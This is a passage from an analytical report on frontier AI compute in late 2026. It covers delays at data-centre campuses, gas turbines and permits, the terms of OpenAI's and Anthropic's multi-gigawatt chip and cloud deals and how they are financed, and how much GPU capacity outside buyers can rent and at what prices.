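Companies' own announcements are less reliable. 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* reported Musk's announcement in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was a working gigawatt cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI replied that the site had only 350 MW of cooling, too little even in winter for the 550,000 chips Musk described, and would reach 1 GW in May, according to 3DTested. It reached 1 GW by the middle of June. Even if Musk meant facility power, the campus did not reach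 1.5 GW before the second half of the year.

Campuses described as "fully operational" may also be far from finished. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) used the phrase for New Carlisle in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were working. Baxtel quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, using it for Fairwater Wisconsin, which had about a sixth of its planned power in July.

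Delays of two to eight months could substantially lower any total for the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects the Shackelford County and New Mexico campuses, with 9.3 million H100e between them, in the last quarter of 2028. If they slip as the 2026 sites did, much of that capacity will arrive in 2029.

### What holds a campus up

Electricity is the most common problem, and the wait for a grid connection is long. In the United States, getting permission to connect takes 3.7 years, according to a figure attributed to Goldman Sachs. Freedom Bunker's *Useless Without Transmission* (2026) takes that figure from a social-media post, so it is weak evidence, but developers do act as if the wait were that long. Epoch AI reports that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites will have their own gas plants to avoid the queue, which it expects to save time but raise costs.

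Colossus 2 is the clearest example. The local grid could not supply it, so SpaceX's AI company bought a disused power station across the state line in Mississippi and filled the site with gas turbines. The campus was running within about eight months of the first land clearing. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional federal utility, connected it to the grid only in late 2026. Musk claims the connection will add almost 1 GW, Skidmore reports in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, but TVA has not confirmed this. For comparison, the Department of Energy and TVA are spending $581 million on 84 projects that will add about 2.5 GW of grid capacity across eight states.

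Turbines are scarce too. SemiAnalysis found that Musk's company accounted for 67% of the order book of Solaris, which rents out gas turbines, and that Solaris expected to have just over 1.1 GW running for the company by the second quarter of 2027. Cleanview, which tracks data centres and power projects, lists an order for five large turbines from Doosan of South Korea, totalling 1.9 GW, for permanent supply.

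In February 2026 environmental and civil rights groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines they said had no permit. Mississippi later approved 41 turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity, and campaigners appealed and filed a federal lawsuit. In July the company reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over the following year, and in November state regulators upheld the permit for the 41. The campus kept growing throughout, which suggests that legal challenges add cost and risk more often than they halt a site that is already running. But part of the new grid power will have to replace supply from the removed turbines. At Epoch AI's usual multiplier, the finished campus needs about 2.1 GW, close to what the 41 permitted turbines and the grid connection would provide together.

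Prometheus also depends partly on gas. Cleanview reports that the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW plants for the campus and aimed to finish them in the third quarter of 2026, later than May, when Epoch AI forecast that the campus would reach 1 GW. At Hyperion, by contrast, Epoch AI expected grid equipment for a 1.8 GW load to be in service in December 2026, more than a year before the first computing halls are due to open. Hyperion will eventually need ten gas-fired plants with more than 7 GW in total, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*.

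Politics could become a larger obstacle in Texas. The state stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months in late 2026 and resumed in November. It then approved about 5 GW within days, bringing the permitted total to about 26 GW, according to Cleanview. One of the new permits allows 620 gas engines at the Shackelford County campus, with 2,582 MW of capacity. The campus's earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what it needs.

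Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has said she would pause all data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW before then. She has said she can't stop projects that already hold permits, so a pause would have little effect on the Abilene and Shackelford County campuses and would mainly affect those due after 2028.

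Data centres face local opposition in other states too. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the smaller Stargate sites is planned, has banned future data centres, and residents are fighting the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan. Companies also change their plans. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene this year and moved the capacity elsewhere.

### Records to 2028, and what a figure for 2030 assumes

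The record for the largest single site rose from 80,000 H100e, at a Google campus in August 2024, to 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. A line fitted to the ten records shows growth of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. This rate is rough because there are so few records and each is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied the data at random 1,000 times, 90% of the results lay between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

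The trend has held since. Extending it to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100e, and Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.475 million. The record for power doubled more slowly, every ten months.

Epoch AI's June list also named the sites it expected to hold the record next:

- New Carlisle, with 820,000 H100e in June 2026
- Colossus 2, with 1.1 million in July 2026
- Goodnight, a campus for Google DeepMind, with 2.0 million in October 2027
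- QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, with 3.5 million in November 2027
- Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028

New Carlisle never regained the record, because it reached that size only in October, when Colossus 2 was already larger. Epoch AI expects no site to beat Colossus 2 by much before the second half of 2027. It thought Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would then bring the record back to the trend, but that now looks doubtful. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids, probably a Meta site, to 2.25 million H100e, according to its database change log, *AI data centers updates*. Its projection for Hyperion has risen to 4.1 million since June, but the trend line passes 5 million in January 2028 and 7 million in April. Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have 4.5 million in the second quarter. Staying on the trend would take a site of more than 15 million H100e by the end of 2028, about three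 times the size of the New Mexico campus.

A faster builder could still fill some of that gap with a campus that nobody has started yet. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun, which limits its view to two or three years ahead. Its database has entries up to 2030, but Epoch AI claims to cover the largest sites only until 2028.

Any figure for 2030 therefore depends on assumptions about campuses that don't exist. One option is to extend the trend. If computing capacity doubled every seven months from Colossus 2's present size, a single site would have about 190 million H100e at the end of 2030. If power doubled every ten months, the site would need about 37 GW, more than three times New York City's peak demand. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it would cost about $1.4 trillion. That is hard to believe, so the growth of single sites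 will probably slow before then.

Counting only the sites that Epoch AI tracks is the opposite extreme, because it assumes that companies will start nothing new for four years. They clearly plan to build more. Microsoft has approval for 15 more buildings in Wisconsin, Meta talks of 5 GW at Hyperion, and Heffernan describes a SpaceX plan for 10 GW around Memphis. Contracts for chips and cloud capacity also run past 2030. A forecast between the two extremes needs assumptions about how many of these plans go ahead, how late they run, how much more efficient chips become, and whether states keep issuing permits.

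Much of the evidence about capacity in 2030 won't exist for some time, because some campuses that will be running by then may not have been started. Going from the first land clearing to 1 GW of facility power took about 16 months at Colossus 2, 25 at New Carlisle and, if the last two buildings have opened, 29 at Abilene. A company building at Abilene's pace could clear the land in mid-2028 and still reach 1 GW by the end of 2030. At Colossus 2's pace, it could wait until the summer of 2029.

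## What do the multi-gigawatt chip and cloud deals commit anyone to?

Most of the compute planned for the rest of the decade depends on deals that OpenAI and Anthropic have made with chip makers and cloud companies. An announcement of "up to 5 GW" may describe a goal or a binding obligation, depending on the terms.

### From letter of intent to running chips

A large deal often starts with a letter of intent or a term sheet, which sets out what the two sides hope to agree. Either can usually withdraw at this stage. A signed contract or order follows, with quantities, prices and delivery dates, but it may still have conditions. For example, the customer may be free to leave if the supplier fails to find a site or a loan. Large contracts are often take-or-pay, meaning the customer must pay for an agreed minimum whether or not it uses it. The last stage is delivery, when the chips have power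 and are running.

Take-or-pay contracts also depend on delivery. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If a data centre is late, Anthropic doesn't pay for it but also doesn't have the compute, and its right to cancel after a serious breach would not get it other chips quickly.

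A deal for chips already in use can be easier to end than one for equipment that hasn't arrived. Anthropic already uses the chips it rents from SpaceX, but it can give them up on 90 days' notice. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom except in a default, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, although much of that equipment won't arrive until 2027 or later.

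### OpenAI's deals

OpenAI announced seven large supply deals between July 2025 and January 2026. The table gives the terms as the companies announced them, except for the dollar figures for Oracle and Cerebras, which come from press reports.

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Form when announced | Later changes and delivery dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025 | 4.5 GW, about $300 billion over five years | contract | two largest campuses due in late 2028 |
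| Nvidia | September 2025 | at least 10 GW, with up to $100 billion of investment by Nvidia | letter of intent | replaced in February 2026 |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | contract | first 1 GW due in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI | term sheet | deliveries due from late 2026 to the end of 2029 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services | contract | no delivery dates announced |
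| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | contract | $100 billion over eight years added in February 2026 |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 GW, more than $10 billion | contract | deliveries due through 2028 |

Nvidia's deal with OpenAI changed the most. Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would invest the $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt came into use. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares as part of a $110 billion funding round, and OpenAI announced plans for 5 GW of Nvidia systems, half the 10 GW first announced.

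AMD's contract gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying AMD chips. OpenAI gains the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises.

Adding up the gigawatts across these deals would count some capacity twice. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply chips, while Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon supply data centres with chips already installed. Many of those chips are Nvidia's, so a gigawatt at an Oracle campus may also count towards Nvidia's total.

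Some of these terms may have changed since the announcements. OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing only confidentially, as Tom's Hardware noted, so it hasn't had to publish its obligations as Anthropic has. The campuses give some idea of what has been delivered. The Abilene site is running, but Oracle's two largest campuses for OpenAI are not.

### Anthropic's deals

Anthropic's contracts are easier to compare because its prospectus lists amounts and dates. Most of the figures below come from the amended version of 2 November, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The gigawatt figures come from earlier announcements.

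| Supplier | Amount | Period | Announced capacity | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | none given for this contract | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | up to 5 GW | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | from November 2026 | up to 1 GW | only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
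| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161 billion | mostly from 2027 | about 3.5 GW of TPUs, 2027–2031 | only in a default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 | none given | yes, on 90 days' notice |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | to 2033 | none given | contract depends on Nscale finding finance |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | to 2034 | none given | yes, for $34.9 billion of it |

Several of these deals have grown. In November 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported the original Microsoft deal, whose minimum had risen by half by this autumn. Google's minimum was $111.1 billion in the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the gigawatt figures for Amazon and Broadcom.

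Lambda and Nscale are neoclouds, and their contracts are much less secure. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, wrote in November that Anthropic may end the $34.9 billion Lambda contract because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site. Nscale still had to raise the money for its contract. Together, the two contracts are worth $79.5 billion, about 9% of everything Anthropic had committed to.

The Anthropic Direct leasing programme adds longer obligations. Forlini reported rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Some site leases run much longer. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a filing by the developer TeraWulf includes a 20-year lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Global Data Center Hub pointed out that power contracts can also run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Anthropic will therefore still be paying for buildings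 and electricity in the 2030s, long after the first chips' leases have ended, and will need to refill the sites with new chips or find other tenants.

### Adding up Anthropic's obligations

Anthropic's commitments, mostly for compute and related infrastructure, totaled $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment and $900.9 billion in the next one, eight days later. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion of the later total is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Almost all of the remaining $449.3 billion falls between 2031 and 2045.

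Anthropic's payments increase quickly. After the first 12 months, it owes about $381 billion over the 39 months to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reached a similar figure for the five largest deals alone, about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

Most of the increase from $518 billion to $900.9 billion is not new buying, because the $518 billion that Reuters reported in September covered only six partners. The first public version of the filing, on 26 October, left the total blank, and MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with possible spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explained.

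The latest total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay under agreements without a fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Infobae gives a figure of $125 billion to $150 billion for Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031, which is probably most of the same spending.

According to the 2 November amendment, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24% of the total, is in agreements that include termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing, sites or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of that is due in the first 12 months, so Anthropic's near-term payments are much firmer than its later ones.

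The SpaceX rentals may add to the share that Anthropic can cancel. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists them separately from the $213.8 billion and calculates the earliest exits. Anthropic can give notice on one agreement from January 2027, which would end it by early April, and on the other from March, which would end it by the end of May. If the total includes all $120.5 billion of the rentals and none of that overlaps with the $213.8 billion, Anthropic could avoid up to $334 billion, or 37%, leaving about $560 billion of firm commitments.

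### One year's bill in gigawatts and H100e

Anthropic does not give its total in gigawatts, but the $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months can illustrate how to convert a dollar amount into compute.

The first step is to price a year's use of a gigawatt, which comes to about $14 billion by two estimates. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity rose from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged 1.13 GW, so each gigawatt cost about $14.4 billion. Renting GB200s at $3.30 per chip-hour, with 2,090 W per chip, would cost about $13.8 billion per gigawatt for a year.

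Dividing $70.7 billion by $14.4 billion gives an average of 4.9 GW between October 2026 and September 2027. Converting that to H100e depends on the chips. If Anthropic keeps the 1.4 GW it had at the end of 2025, at 0.87 million H100e per gigawatt, and the other 3.5 GW matches the GB200's 1.21 million per gigawatt, its fleet would average about 5.4 million H100e over the year, roughly twice its size in the third quarter of 2026.

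This estimate assumes that Anthropic pays the same per gigawatt as OpenAI did, that all the money is rent for that year rather than deposits, and that none of it buys compute at short-term prices. The last assumption is doubtful. If $20 billion of the bill were for capacity at $4.50 per H100e-hour, the price Google is paying SpaceX, the fleet would average only 4.3 million H100e. But Anthropic's cheaper Trainium chips and TPUs may give it more compute for its money.

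The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, citing two people with knowledge of the company's plans, reported that Anthropic would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. The 4.9 GW average is about what growth from 3.5 to 7 GW would produce. The 3.5 GW is also well below the 5 to 6 GW that outside forecasters had expected by the end of 2026.

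At the same price, the Amazon deal's minimum of $110 billion over ten years pays for an average of about 0.8 GW, compared with the "up to 5 GW" announced. If Trainium costs half as much per gigawatt, the minimum pays for 1.5 GW. Anthropic may well buy the rest, since it has been short of compute all year, but it doesn't have to.

### OpenAI's plans to 2030

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at a little over 30 GW and about $1.4 trillion, spread over many years. OpenAI has since given investors smaller figures. In February it planned to spend $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). By December the plan had fallen to around $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Freedom Bunker's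 *From Bad To Worse* (2026).

The table converts each plan into capacity. It assumes that all three plans cover 2026 to 2030, and that OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and ends that year with 5.5 GW. It also assumes that after 2026, OpenAI's fleet grows at a steady rate and costs $14.4 billion per gigawatt per year.

| Plan | Compute spending | Implied capacity at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
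| February 2026 | $600 billion | about 15 GW |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | about 29 GW |
| December 2026 | about $750 billion | about 23 GW |

Only the July plan comes close to the 30 GW that Altman described. The capacity figures are more likely too high than too low, because newer chips cost more per gigawatt. At August 2025 prices, a gigawatt of H100s rented for about $7.8 billion a year, a little over half the price of a gigawatt of GB200s. If chips in 2029 continue that pattern, OpenAI's money will buy fewer gigawatts than these figures suggest, although each will provide much more computing power. The plans may also define compute spending differently, so some of the change between them could reflect accounting differences.

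Slow construction may hold OpenAI back even if it has the money. After the American elections in November, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said local opposition could delay some projects, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*.

### Will the money be found?

Anthropic is a useful test of whether a lab can finance such deals, because its annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for that programme and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. About $34.5 billion of the debt was for more than 1 GW of TPUs, and the other $15.2 billion was for buildings at five sites totalling 1.43 GW of IT power.

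The company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic borrowed $34.5 billion in three layers. Broadcom guarantees the first two, which total $30 billion and are repaid first. The larger of them pays 5.75% interest. The last $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. Some lenders were therefore willing to rely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips, but they supplied only 13% of the money.

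The guarantees may be harder to scale up than the loans. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW for the frontier labs by 2028. At the price of the first batch, the chips alone would cost about $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, it could owe up to $580 billion in a collapse, which would be hard for any supplier to promise.

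Lenders have since accepted a guarantee covering a smaller share of the loan. A second deal for Anthropic in October raised $63 billion, with Broadcom's maximum exposure at about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That is 68% of the loan, compared with 84% in the first deal. This supports Epoch AI's expectation that lenders would become more comfortable with such deals. Even at 68%, though, the exposure on 20 GW would be about $470 billion.

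Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. If Anthropic's business weakened, Broadcom could be exposed as both lender and guarantor while demand for its chips was falling.

Anthropic can pay its near-term bills. It had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock-market listing and a private share sale raised another $107.3 billion in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some of the November money went to existing shareholders. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put the company's expected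 share at $84.6 billion, based on a lower share price than it finally got. These sums come to at least $216 billion, enough to cover Anthropic's bills for the first 12 months three times over.

Anthropic would need another $235 billion from revenue or new borrowing, about $55 billion a year, to cover everything due before the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. If partner fees and marketing took about 19% of that, as they did in the first half, about $55 billion would be left. That would cover the yearly amount but leave nothing for staff or extra short-term compute, so Anthropic needs more growth, though much less than it has had so far.

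Revenue could fall while the bills stay fixed. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave with little notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered, a little over 1% of what it has promised its suppliers. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. That may not be enough if a price war cuts revenue across the industry.

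Anthropic also warned investors that some suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build sites, and that they might deliver late, deliver less or not deliver at all. Lambda's missed deadline and Nscale's search for funding suggest that this is already happening. Patience noted that in November investors were charging CoreWeave, a much larger neocloud, around 15% on its unsecured bonds. Nvidia had said that it would support neoclouds only once they had their own financing and working capacity. Epoch AI's case study doesn't test this weakness, because Google and Broadcom backed the projects it examined. The neoclouds may therefore run short of money before the labs do.

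Physical shortages could delay even fully financed projects. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that the industry faced "a huge shortage of the power and labor" it needed. Anthropic's prospectus also lists slow grid connections, permit lawsuits and chip shortages as risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. These problems seem to limit Anthropic more than money does until at least late 2027, when its annual payments rise sharply.

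OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Wall Street Journal report put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cited The Information. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* reported that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had secured only $11 billion.

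The forecast for 2027 already assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion. If revenue fell 20% short, OpenAI would have $21 billion less than planned, slightly more than the reduced funding round. It could draw on the money it raised in February for a while, but then it would need new investors or a smaller compute budget. A $750 billion budget leaves $700 billion to spend in the four years after 2026.

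## How much compute can an outside buyer get today?

Long contracts like OpenAI's and Anthropic's reserve compute years in advance, so a newcomer can rent only a small part of what exists. In late 2026, a new customer could probably get a few thousand chips within weeks. If it waited a few months and paid about $2 billion a year, it could perhaps get 50,000. By then, the AI chips running worldwide probably had the combined computing power of more than 24 million H100s.

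### The rest of the world

Of the about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 12 million to 16 million were probably running. The five frontier labs had about 6.1 million of those, which leaves 5.9 million to 9.9 million for everyone else. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's compute. Its median estimates for the five fleets add up to 38% of the total if 16 million H100e were running, but 51% if only 12 million were, so the claim depends on how quickly owners installed their chips.

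The compute outside any one lab is larger than the compute outside all five, because it includes the other four labs' fleets. The compute outside OpenAI was between 10.3 million and 14.3 million H100e.

Nobody has published a full breakdown of who uses the compute outside the five labs, but the estimates for Google and Meta allow a partial one. Search, advertising and Google's other non-frontier products used about 0.7 million H100e. Meta used about 0.8 million outside its AI lab, mostly for recommendation systems. These systems are now large transformers, like the models behind ChatGPT, and Meta credits them with much of a 30% increase in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Meta therefore has little reason to rent out those chips.

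Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute sold, or about 1 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips, which the researchers Grunewald and Fist put at more than 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024. It also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, where they compete with other outside buyers.

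Subtracting these users' compute leaves about 4 million to 7.5 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks its likely users include smaller model developers and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also need compute. Microsoft and Amazon use some of their chips for their own products and models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so they exclude the chips Meta designs for itself, which were few in 2025. All of the five except Meta are major cloud companies, and those four owned about 60% of the world's compute. An outsider who wants to rent can therefore choose from a few large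 sellers, plus the neoclouds.

### The rented pool

The rented pool probably had between 4.5 million and 10 million H100e at the end of 2025. The table gives the figures behind that range in millions of H100e. The last two columns are the author's estimates.

| Owner of the chips | Sold | Probably running | Rented out, low | Rented out, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
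| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 6.9 | 4.1–5.5 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Neoclouds, other companies and governments | 4.2 | 2.5–3.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Total | 16.1 | 10.0–12.3 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

The table leaves out Meta, SpaceX and Chinese owners. Google's figure starts with the half of its running compute that goes to its cloud division, then subtracts the 35% of that half that probably serves Gemini. For the other owners, the low estimate assumes that customers rent half of the running chips, and the high estimate assumes that they rent all of them. The high estimate is certainly too high, since Microsoft and Amazon have products of their own and some companies buy chips only for themselves.

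OpenAI and Anthropic rented about 2.9 million H100e of this pool, or 29% to 65% of it. That leaves 1.6 million to 7.1 million for all other customers, including the other labs. Meta, for example, signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025.

CoreWeave publishes the most detailed accounts of any neocloud, and its figures show how quickly large customers take new capacity. The table combines its quarterly reports, *2Q26 Results* (2026) and *2025 Annual Report*.

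| Date | Active power | Contracted power | Revenue backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | over 360 MW | – | $15 billion |
| September 2025 | about 590 MW | 2.9 GW | $55.6 billion |
| End of 2025 | over 850 MW | – | $66.8 billion |
| June 2026 | over 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW | $104.2 billion |
| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave has 1.7 GW of active power, meaning capacity that is running. If that figure refers to IT power, it supports about 1.6 to 2.1 million H100e, roughly the size of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. CoreWeave (2026) expects to have more than 1.85 GW by the end of the year.

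CoreWeave's contracted power includes sites that it has secured but that aren't running yet, and customers haven't necessarily signed for it. According to CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), more than 1 GW of this power was still unsold in November 2025, and the company expected most of it to come online within 12 to 24 months. A newcomer willing to wait could have ordered a very large block at that time.

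CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, is $132.5 billion. That equals more than six years of revenue at the rate the company expects to reach in December 2026. Customers have therefore reserved much more compute than CoreWeave is running today.

CoreWeave depends much less on a single customer than it used to. At the start of 2025 its largest customer accounted for 85% of its backlog, and by the end of the year no customer accounted for more than 35%. But much of the new business came from other very large buyers. CoreWeave (2025) reported commitments of up to $22.4 billion from OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion from Meta, together up to 55% of the backlog at the end of that year. Smaller customers also get compute, including the model developer Cohere, the trading firm Jane Street and the design company Canva.

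### What a newcomer can rent within weeks

Very little compute has been uncommitted since early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by contract length. Labs dominate four- and five-year contracts, taking blocks of 50 MW, 100 MW or more. A 100 MW block holds about 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Start-ups and smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years. On-demand and spot rentals are often leftover capacity, although some neoclouds specialise in them.

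At the end of 2025, outside buyers could still rent H100s by the hour. The table shows SemiAnalysis's prices for the following months, in dollars per chip-hour. The one-year price is the midpoint of the range that covers the middle half of contracts.

| Month | One-year contract | Middle half of contracts | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
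| January 2026 | 1.78 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 2.08 | 1.80–2.35 | sold out | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | – |

Prices for one-year compute contracts rose 38% between October and March. SemiAnalysis attributed the shortage to programming agents, image and video generation, and the growing use of open-weight models. A jump in memory prices also made servers more expensive, which led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

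SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, and half the providers it asked had none. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some were subletting spare chips. Labs made the shortage worse by renewing their contracts for old H100s, which would otherwise have returned to the market.

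SemiAnalysis has an interest in describing the market as tight, since it sells price data, advises lenders and helps labs find chips, but CoreWeave's behaviour supports its account. In August, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company had little left to sell. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter (International Business Times, *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter*, 2026). In November Intrator said CoreWeave could sell all of its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026). A newcomer can't rent the capacity it holds back, even though those chips are uncommitted.

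Neoclouds' financing also limits how much compute outside buyers can get. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) explained that most lenders will finance a cluster only if a hyperscaler has signed or guaranteed a roughly five-year contract. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a Meta contract, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. In their model, the higher rate cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. A neocloud that wants to serve many small customers on short contracts therefore pays much more to borrow.

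Short-term customers pay more and face stricter terms. Nishball and colleagues modelled a one-year GB300 rental at $6.75 an hour, 69% more than the $4.00 of a six-year contract. They knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals in July, and some of those wanted the whole year's rent in advance. A start-up renting 1,024 H100s at $2.40 an hour would owe about $21.5 million for the year. The usual 25% prepayment would be $5.4 million, so requiring full prepayment puts the cluster out of reach of many buyers even if the hourly price stays the same.

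There are some signs that shorter contracts are becoming easier to get. In the third quarter CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan, its first designed to support shorter customer contracts, though the loan equals only about 7% of what it expects to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. Nvidia has also begun guaranteeing revenue for neoclouds, partly so that they can rent to smaller customers for less than a year.

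### Why the price indexes disagree

SemiAnalysis's one-year series is public only up to April, and later evidence comes from indexes that measure different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the H100 in the same week of October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers rental prices for two chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates by Up to 35%* reports SpaceX's offers and a price from Ornn, which tracks chip rentals.

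| Chip | Kind of price | Date (2026) | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | neocloud transactions | mid-October | 2.74 |
| H100 | SemiAnalysis composite index | mid-November | 2.82 |
| H100 | median advertised price | 12–18 October | 3.53 |
| H200 | Ornn's transactions | late November | 6.53 |
| B200 | implied rental price | 28 November | 9.52 |
| B300 | implied rental price | 28 November | 10.85 |
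| B200 and B300 | SpaceX's offer for small clusters | late November | 10–12 |

The median advertised H100 price was 29% above the transaction price. Sellers advertise the price they hope to get, and customers often negotiate a lower one or rent elsewhere. The median also came from only 36 listings.

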